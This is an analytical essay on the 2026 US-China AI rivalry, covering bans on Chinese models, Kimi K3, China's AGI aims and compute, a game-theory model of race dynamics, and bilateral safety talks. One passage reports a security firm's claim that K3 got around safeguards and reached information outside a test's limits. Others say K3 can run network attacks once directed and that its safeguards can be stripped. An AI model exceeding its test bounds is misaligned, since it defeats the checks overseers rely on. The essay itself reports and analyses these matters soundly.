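Governments first restricted DeepSeek's app, which stores users' data in China. In early 2025 Australia called DeepSeek a threat to national security and banned it from government devices, and Texas, New York and Virginia adopted similar bans. The bans addressed the data storage, which officials could confirm in the app's privacy policy. They did not affect companies that ran DeepSeek's models on their own hardware.

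The proposals of autumn 2026 go much further. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. The section also covers "derivative models", those substantially derived from a listed company's weights or outputs.

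Composer 2 would clearly count as a derivative model. Inkling is a harder case, because Thinking Machines used Kimi's text for only part of Inkling's training. A rule that covered such models would be difficult to enforce, since it is hard to tell from a finished model which other models' answers went into it. The rule might still have a large effect, because companies that sell to the government may drop Chinese models altogether to avoid having to prove anything. As of mid-October, Zhou found no general ban on commercial use.

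American companies have started to market open models as the safe alternative to Chinese ones. Reflection AI released its first, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in Reflection, can profit from open models that others give away, because they need chips to run. Sequoia Capital, another investor, also promotes Reflection but doubts that building more American models will be enough. It proposes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell other American companies the right to train on their models' answers, perhaps with a delay and without the most dangerous skills. The three developers would have to be willing to help their competitors, and so far their terms forbid such training.

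### Whether Kimi K3 repeated the pattern

The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 repeated much of the reaction to R1. Chow described surprise in Washington at how far the American lead had apparently shrunk, although broader tests soon put the lead at four to five months. In *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* (22 July), Raleigh (2026) warned of global dependency, censorship and Chinese leverage over the West.

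But Kimi K3 alarmed people because it was so capable, whereas R1 had alarmed them because it seemed so cheap. After R1, politicians argued mostly about whether chips were reaching China. After K3, officials also had to decide whether to restrict Chinese models inside the United States and how far to limit access to the best American ones, according to Chow. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

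Official measurements also arrived much faster. After R1, CAISI took eight months to publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but it and its British counterpart published tests of K3's hacking abilities before the end of July. People drew opposite conclusions from the results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, posted that they showed America still led. The trade site TechInformed ran a more alarming headline, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Both were accurate. K3 fell well short of the best American models, but it averaged 17 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

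The second reading matters more to a company worried about being hacked, because attackers can download K3 and remove its safeguards. A stronger model from Anthropic or OpenAI does not protect anyone from that.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, attributed such warnings to a campaign by American politicians, companies and academics to spread fear about Chinese models. Their article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treats two quite different stories as parts of this campaign: a New York Times article about China's wish to shape what AI knows, and a security firm's claim that K3 had got around safeguards and reached information outside the limits of a test. The first is largely a matter of interpretation, but other researchers could check the second by downloading K3 and repeating the test, which they could not do with a closed American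 model.

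## Whether China is running the same race

The case for beating China to AGI is strongest if China is trying to get there first. The state's plans, its spending and the statements of Chinese companies suggest that the government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy and stop depending on American chips. Several companies do want AGI, but they don't have enough compute to lead.

### What the state plans

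The AI+ Initiative is China's main policy for putting AI to use. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), set adoption targets. New smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". These targets are vague, since almost any new phone might count as a smart device, but none is a date for AGI or a score for a model to reach.

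China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the years to 2030, in March 2026. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In Euclera's English translation, it calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" at the end of a sentence about AI agents, robots and other technologies. AI+, by contrast, gets most of a chapter and its own list of projects in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and foreign cooperation.

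The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in a short phrase, and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to do so. The writer Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but does not want to stake the country's future on it.

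Costigan also argues that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI and does not imply humanlike intelligence. This argument is weak because Chinese researchers who do want humanlike intelligence use the same term. One is Zhu Songchun, who returned from the United States in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI). According to its *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), BIGAI set up a national key laboratory for general AI with Peking University in 2023, and the education ministry backed a training programme in the field that Zhu had started. So the state does support research that it calls general AI. However, Zhu's work centres on vision, cognition and robotics, and its best-known product is a virtual little girl called Tong Tong. The work looks more like long-term academic research than a crash programme to overtake OpenAI.

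The plan is openly competitive in other ways. Chorzempa compares it to America's AI Action Plan and quotes its military metaphors, such as "storm heavily fortified positions". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed the plan's confidence. One recalled that five years earlier, Chinese science officials had mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States. The trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) presents AI+ as a way to win the initiative in global competition, which it says has moved from the performance of models to whole industries. China is competing, but its plans emphasize adoption and supply more than reaching AGI first.

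Published plans are good evidence of what Beijing will reward, because local officials, banks and companies use them to decide what to fund. A secret programme could exist without appearing in them.

### What the state pays for

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the House Select Committee on China in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. China is also far from outspending the United States, according to figures in Chan (2026), *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of $163 billion each. China's new state venture capital fund has $138 billion. Spending all of it on AI in one year would amount to only about a fifth of the four American companies' total.

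China comes closest to a crash programme in chips. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain in China, and in its Five-Year Plan China promises "unconventional measures" for chips and several other technologies. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of that market before 2023. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

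A country needs chips for factories, phones and weapons as well as AGI, so this spending could serve any of those purposes. The way the state encourages companies to buy domestic chips is better evidence of its aims. According to Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the forum, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly get subsidies that halve their electricity costs. In January officials told technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 only when necessary. A government rushing to reach AGI would want its best developers to have the best chips available, even American ones. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for independence later, which makes more sense if it thinks the competition will last for decades.

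The state has also centralised the planning of computing capacity more than its use. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium explains in the forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. Chinese organisations also tend to keep their own computers. Only about 28% use cloud services, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, so scarce chips are scattered across many small sites. The plan gives Beijing more say over where data centres go and calls for a national system that finds idle capacity and sends work to it.

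Such a system can help a hospital or a small company that needs a few chips for an afternoon, but it is much less useful for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them. The plan also says that companies should build and run computing infrastructure according to market principles, with the government buying or renting some of it. Sun concludes that the state is not directing companies to build particular models. The plan's call for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters would fit a race to AGI better. But a feasibility study is only an early step toward building a cluster, and Chan notes that American companies already deploy AI chips by the hundreds of thousands.

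### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing, where leading figures from four Chinese developers spoke. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged English translation. Li Guangmi, who moderated the closing panel, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

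| Speaker | Forecast | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent, formerly of OpenAI | "Quite high" | Chipmaking machines, too few paying business customers, too little risky research |
| Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | 20% | Compute, cautious investors |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No figure, but optimistic, especially about consumer products | Businesses that are reluctant to pay |
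| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No figure, but hopeful about younger researchers | A research gap, too little time for new ideas |

Lin called 20% "already very optimistic", and a second translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), gives the same number. It is easy to read too much into this number, because Lin was guessing which company would lead, not whether a Chinese company would build AGI. If AGI would give the winner lasting dominance, a 20% chance of a Chinese lead would hardly reassure an American official.

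In an earlier talk, Tang had warned against taking too much comfort from China's success with open models. He said American companies kept most of their models closed and the gap "might still be widening". Geopolitechs translates this more mildly, saying the gap "may not have narrowed". Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) supports the stronger version, reporting that speakers thought the gap was wide and could grow. But on Epoch's index, the Chinese lag had shortened by a month or two by July.

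### Why compute was so short

Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He thought it also mattered that OpenAI and its American rivals put a great deal of their compute into research on next-generation models, while Chinese developers used most of theirs for "delivery", the work they owed their customers.

This makes the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese developer has 10 and uses 80% for delivery. That leaves the American company 50 units for research and the Chinese company two, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in research compute. Lin gave no shares, so these are only illustrative, but they show why a company with many customers can still struggle to try new ideas.

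Yao traced the shortage to chip manufacturing, especially lithography machines, and thought China was already strong in electricity and infrastructure. Lin hoped scarcity would force Chinese engineers to design models and chips together. He regretted missing a chance to do so in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him what AI models would look like in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip, and he could not tell them. Models kept the same basic design, the transformer, so a chip built for it would have been worthwhile.

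The shortage also affects what research people attempt. Yao said Chinese teams could usually reproduce something within months once others had proved it possible, but were reluctant to work on problems that might have no solution. Nathan Lambert, the Olmo researcher, formed a similar view on a tour of Chinese laboratories. He told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs* that they were fast followers that take an idea someone else has proved and make it better and cheaper. A developer that mainly follows is unlikely to reach AGI first, though it might get there soon afterwards.

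### Companies that do want AGI

Some Chinese companies do not share Beijing's caution about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said publicly that he wants to create it, and Chan says Alibaba also talks about trying. At AGI-Next, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that abandoning AGI would mean giving up "the upper bound of human civilization", a line he took from a conversation with Kimi, his company's model. Tang suggested that computers' advantages in storage, programming and search might together amount to superintelligence in some areas, and he thought AI might one day be conscious.

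Talking about AGI helps companies attract researchers and investors in both China and California. But Chinese developers also spend scarce compute on large general models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, an expensive choice for a company that only wants to automate factories. Their most immediate rivals are often other Chinese developers. Tang described Zhipu, Qwen and Kimi as constantly chasing each other, with the lead changing from one release to the next.

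Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but without the money, chips and coordination that a national race would bring. An American can accept this and still worry that the Chinese state would take over a successful company's work.

### Military use and changing aims

China's armed forces also want AI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous weapons and networked information. Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. These are good reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but they are little evidence of a race to AGI, because an army can use drones and targeting software without AGI.

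A harder objection to answer is that aims can change. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to Beijing's policy and partly to the constraints they face. If a chip shortage is part of why China is not racing to AGI, a better supply might bring it into the race. People can therefore accept Chan's description of China's present aims and still want to deny it chips.

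Beijing could also take chips from other uses. By Chan's figures, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, planned 500,000. Suppose the government gave a tenth of these, 125,000 chips, to one developer, and each sustained 100 trillion operations a second, a quarter of what a good Nvidia chip might manage. To repeat the training of GPT-5, as Epoch estimates it, they would need:

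6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (125,000 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or about two months

The estimate assumes that the factories meet their targets and that engineers can make so many Chinese chips work together, which is difficult. GPT-5 is also far behind the best American models now. Even so, the estimate suggests that China could start a serious national project within months of deciding to, though taking the lead would be much harder.

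China could hide such a decision more easily than its effects. A project of this size would need a very large data centre and a lot of electricity, and other Chinese companies would notice if their chips stopped arriving. Leading developers might also stop publishing weights and research. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models. This could be an early sign of such a change, but it could equally be an attempt to protect a valuable export. So far, no public evidence clearly points to a secret project, though outsiders might not recognise one in its first months.

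### How Chinese speakers use the race

Chinese officials and companies use the story of a race for their own purposes, as American ones do. State media presented R1 as proof that the American chip blockade had failed, which also made Beijing's policy of self-reliance look good. The Global Times made a similar argument in a September 2026 article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The article cited a gap of only 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index as a reason for American anxiety, though such percentages are a poor measure of the lag in months.

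The story also helps Chinese AI companies sell shares. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong shortly before AGI-Next, and Yicai Global reported that Zhipu's shares soared. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society places them in a wave of listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai that included the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Investors have more reason to buy shares in a Chinese chip designer if they expect China to replace Nvidia's chips with its own, and in a model developer if they think it could become China's OpenAI. But the companies also had ordinary reasons to list. Zhipu, for example, needed money because it was spending far more on research than it earned.

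Zhipu also gains from following national policy. It adapted its GLM models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final because, Sun argues, public bodies had in practice made this a condition for large contracts. Zhipu therefore has good reason to describe its work as contributing to China's independence, whatever its founders most want to build.

Modest forecasts can also be useful to the people who make them. Complaining about a chip shortage supports a request for more chips, and a company that seems far behind looks less threatening to Washington. Li closed the AGI-Next panel by calling for more capital and compute for "China's AGI industry", and Tang suggested that the government could help researchers like Lin get more time for new ideas. Lambert said Chinese developers were eager to impress Western audiences and that communications staff sat in on his meetings,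 as they would at many American companies.

These motives are a reason to treat the speakers' words with care, but not to dismiss them. They spoke in Chinese to a Chinese audience, so they probably did not aim their remarks mainly at Washington. Lin joked that he was not supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. Tang gave his warning within days of Zhipu's listing, when an optimistic message would have suited shareholders better. Spending figures and Epoch's estimates of training runs also point to a compute shortage, so the case for it does not depend on whether the speakers were sincere.

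### Chinese statements since the summer of 2026

Chinese officials have rejected the idea of a race more and more openly. In June, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to the Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. He also called for more open-source development and opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security, as Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported.

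The full text, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, shows that he takes very capable AI seriously. He asked the audience, among other questions, "How to get along with thinking machines?" His demand for human control sets a condition on how countries build such machines but does not commit China to not building them.

A proposal to slow down soon showed how little the two sides trust each other. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow development and the US government to tighten chip controls. China's foreign ministry called his warnings fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who blamed American anxiety and argued that no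 winner could escape AI's dangers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in the article that Sputnik republished, predicted that every company would want the others to slow down while it kept going.

This response is weak evidence that China wants to reach AGI first. Amodei had combined the slowdown with measures that would hold China back further, so even a Chinese government with no interest in AGI would have had reason to object. An offer to limit both countries' largest training runs equally, with inspections, would be a better test of Beijing's aims.

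Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments held official talks on AI, as they had in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned another round for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had recommended this kind of channel. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the race story hides how far AI research and supply chains cross borders, and favors small practical steps over a grand bargain. After the visit, Liang (2026) asked in a Chinese state magazine article, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, whether the two powers could compete without permanent confrontation.

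China's ambassador, Xie Feng, still used the race metaphor, telling Newsweek that relations should be "a race of catching up with one another", without a winner and a loser. That position is easy to take for the country that is behind, and it doesn't tell us what China would do if it caught up.

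## Whether talk of a race produces one

A government with no plan to race to AGI might adopt one if it comes to believe that its rival already has one. American warnings that China is racing could therefore be false at first and become true a few years later. Researchers have worried about this for almost as long as Americans have talked about an AI race, and the diplomacy of 2026 is a partial test of their concern.

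### From a 2018 warning to a "dangerous fiction"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, wrote an early version of the argument in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan. Their paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. They thought the race had some basis in fact, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the idea of an AI arms race misread the risks of AI and added new ones.

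Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". For him, the fiction is mainly about what China is doing. But in another passage, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. These views fit together awkwardly, because the prospect of a permanent lead would give both countries a reason to race even if nobody told stories about it.

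Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that China is not obviously racing but warn that it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. Transformer calls the narrative a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. Neither judgement is independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, since Transformer's writer is a co-author of his, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of this part of their argument.

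All of them describe a version of the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a race. For example, the United States might restrict China's access to chips because it fears a Chinese lead. China might then see this as an attempt to hold it back and invest heavily in its own chips, which would alarm the United States further.

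### A two-player example

An invented example shows how talk of a race could produce one. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to develop AI cautiously or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

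Both countries do best if both are cautious. The worst result for either is to be cautious while the other races. If A thinks B will race with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

Caution: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

Racing: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

Racing is the better choice only when 3 − p is greater than 4 − 4p, that is, when p is above one third. If p is 20%, A expects 3.2 from caution and 2.8 from racing. If p is 50%, it expects 2 from caution and 2.5 from racing.

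Suppose each country initially sees a 20% chance that the other will race, so both are cautious. A's politicians then announce that the two are in a race. B raises its estimate to 50% and starts racing, A sees this and races too, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. A's politicians can then cite the race as evidence that they were right, even though their announcement caused it.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Graylin also described the competition as a stag hunt, but his stag was superintelligence, whereas here it is mutual caution. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Anyone who wants to race presumably thinks that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman say that, on those assumptions, a race raises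 the risk of a great-power war, a loss of control over AI and the erosion of liberal democracy.

The story can also change what people believe about the prize. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing brings 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p. That is more than the 4 − 4p from caution whatever p is, so A should race even if it is certain that B will be cautious. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance does not help and only an agreement that both sides can enforce would. A smaller rise, to 3.5, would make racing the better choice once p passes one fifth instead of one third.

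The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an extreme case in which the first-mover advantage is so large that each side would launch an unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. If that case holds, talk of a decisive advantage may do more harm than talk of Chinese intentions. Good evidence that China is not racing can lower the estimated probability that it is, but this makes no difference to someone who would race anyway.

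Beliefs about danger can instead favor caution. If a race between the two would probably end in war or a loss of control, it might be worth −1 to each instead of 2. With the original payoff of 3 for racing alone, caution is then always better. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that officials would reason like this. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

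### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is that each country has several competing developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be racing one another even if China had no AI industry. When Anthropic dropped a commitment from its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, a critical essay on a personal website, quotes this as an example of the race metaphor causing harm. But Kaplan did not mention China in that remark, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American.

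Adding players makes caution harder to keep up. Suppose there are five developers, and each will be cautious with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them races is:

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%

That is above the one-third threshold, even though nobody has much reason to fear any particular developer. The calculation assumes that one developer racing is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about what they call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome.

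The example also treats the two countries as equals, but Chinese developers have much less compute, so racing alone offers China less than it offers the United States. The players in the example choose only once, while real governments can look at each other's data centres, chip purchases and new models and then choose again. This should help them correct a mistaken fear, if they can interpret what they see. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. In that period p is largely guesswork, so a confident story has more influence.

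### The missile gap

The best-known case of a false alarm contributing to an arms race is the "missile gap" of about 1960. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

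The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American analysts lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and later evidence suggests that only about four were ready for use. By then, fear of a Soviet lead had helped speed up American missile programmes. Kennedy's administration kept expanding them after the estimate was lowered, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now far behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built more intercontinental missiles, overtaking the United States around 1970. Historians disagree about how much of this was a response to the American build-up, but the events happened in the order one would expect if talk of a race were self-fulfilling.

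Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap fits that description, since the Air Force produced the highest estimates of Soviet strength and would operate many of the new missiles.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Americans in 1960 wrongly thought they were behind, whereas most Americans in 2026 correctly thought they were ahead. The doubtful claim about China concerns its aims, which satellites cannot photograph, so it is much harder to settle than a claim about missile numbers. Missile makers had only one customer, while AI companies sell to millions of people and would be building data centres even without a Chinese threat. Finally, AI can help design better AI, as missiles could not do for missiles, so ignoring a real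 gap could do far more harm than it would have in 1960.

### What silence would not change

People who defend the race narrative can reply that the rivalry has real causes. The two governments are at odds over Taiwan, and both armed forces want AI. China announced its ambition to lead in AI before most Americans worried about it. If every American politician stopped saying "race", officials in Beijing would still see the chip controls and the new American data centres. They might even be more alarmed by a rival that builds quickly and says little than by one that boasts.

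The record since 2017 also counts against the strong form of the argument. After nine years of American talk about a race, the Chinese state still does not seem set on reaching AGI first. Its push for domestic chips seems to be a response more to American actions than to American talk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage, possibly including over Taiwan. The controls do not fully explain the chip push, however, because China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022.

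The evidence that the story changed American behaviour is better. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, people in Washington at first worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China reaching AGI first. Policy came to combine support for American companies with measures to slow China down, beginning with the October 2022 export controls. Talk of a race can therefore matter even if nobody in Beijing listens to it, because it affects American policy, and Beijing has to respond to that policy. Still, the story did not determine policy, since the Trump administration talked about the race constantly and approved the H200 chip for sale to China anyway.

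Aschenbrenner gives a different reply, that a lead leaves room for caution. Rendall and colleagues raise three objections. China might attack before the United States got that far, an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a would-be dictator at home, and the government might not choose to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

A further difficulty is that American companies also compete with each other, so no single company controls the national lead. Anthropic and OpenAI released the world's two strongest models in the same month, November 2026. If Anthropic had paused for six months to work on safety, it would have lost its place to OpenAI long before any Chinese company caught up. Only the government, or an agreement among the companies, could use the lead over China to pause. But a government that wanted to pause could sustain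 a longer one with China eight months behind than with China level, so the argument for a lead still has some force.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, two years after their talks in Geneva, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The agreement suggests that talk of a race does not make cooperation impossible.

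Race talk did not keep Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, from becoming the main American spokesman for the talks with China on AI. That spring he had written on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, according to Transformer. By September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. The two countries' negotiators took up AI that month during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk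 notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI: the channel for incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses only the term "AI".

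CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. President Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity, while Xi was more cautious, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Bessent said in a speech in New York in November that the dialogue would have the two governments compare ways of testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, but that neither would commit to slowing down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Comparing tests resembles a recommendation by Rendall and colleagues, who point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks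 that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated his demand for human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two had agreed on basic safeguards. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, so the claim needs better confirmation. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

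The American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described warm gestures between the leaders despite the new friction over chips, and expected them to meet again in Miami in December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs would test how far relations could improve.

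### Whether race talk prevented, delayed or prompted the talks

The narrative of a race was as prominent as ever in early 2026, but it did not prevent the US and Chinese governments from agreeing to new talks in May.

The race narrative may have delayed safety talks between the two countries. Two years passed between Geneva and the Beijing summit, but in that time the United States also changed presidents and fought a trade war with China, and either could explain the gap. The best evidence of harm is a story from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reported. This is one person's remark, and Beijing agreed to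 safety talks within a year. But a list of summit agreements would not show this kind of harm, because advocates who lose an argument inside a government rarely leave a public record.

The rivalry gave Washington one reason to talk to Beijing. Former US officials told Chow that the dialogue would help the United States learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is what a government wants to know about a competitor. Bessent's remark about the top two AI powers follows the same reasoning. But the two leaders also wanted to protect a trade truce, and AI models had become capable enough to cause serious incidents. Either of these might have led to the dialogue without any talk of a race.

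The talks are also a fairly easy test of cooperation, because avoiding an accident does not require either side to give up its lead. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. In the two-player example, a channel for incidents might lower each country's estimate of how reckless the other is being, and new chip restrictions might raise it again, but neither would change the prize for coming first. An agreement that slowed both countries would be much harder to reach while their leaders believed that coming second meant permanent defeat, and the dialogue that Bessent described is not aimed at one.
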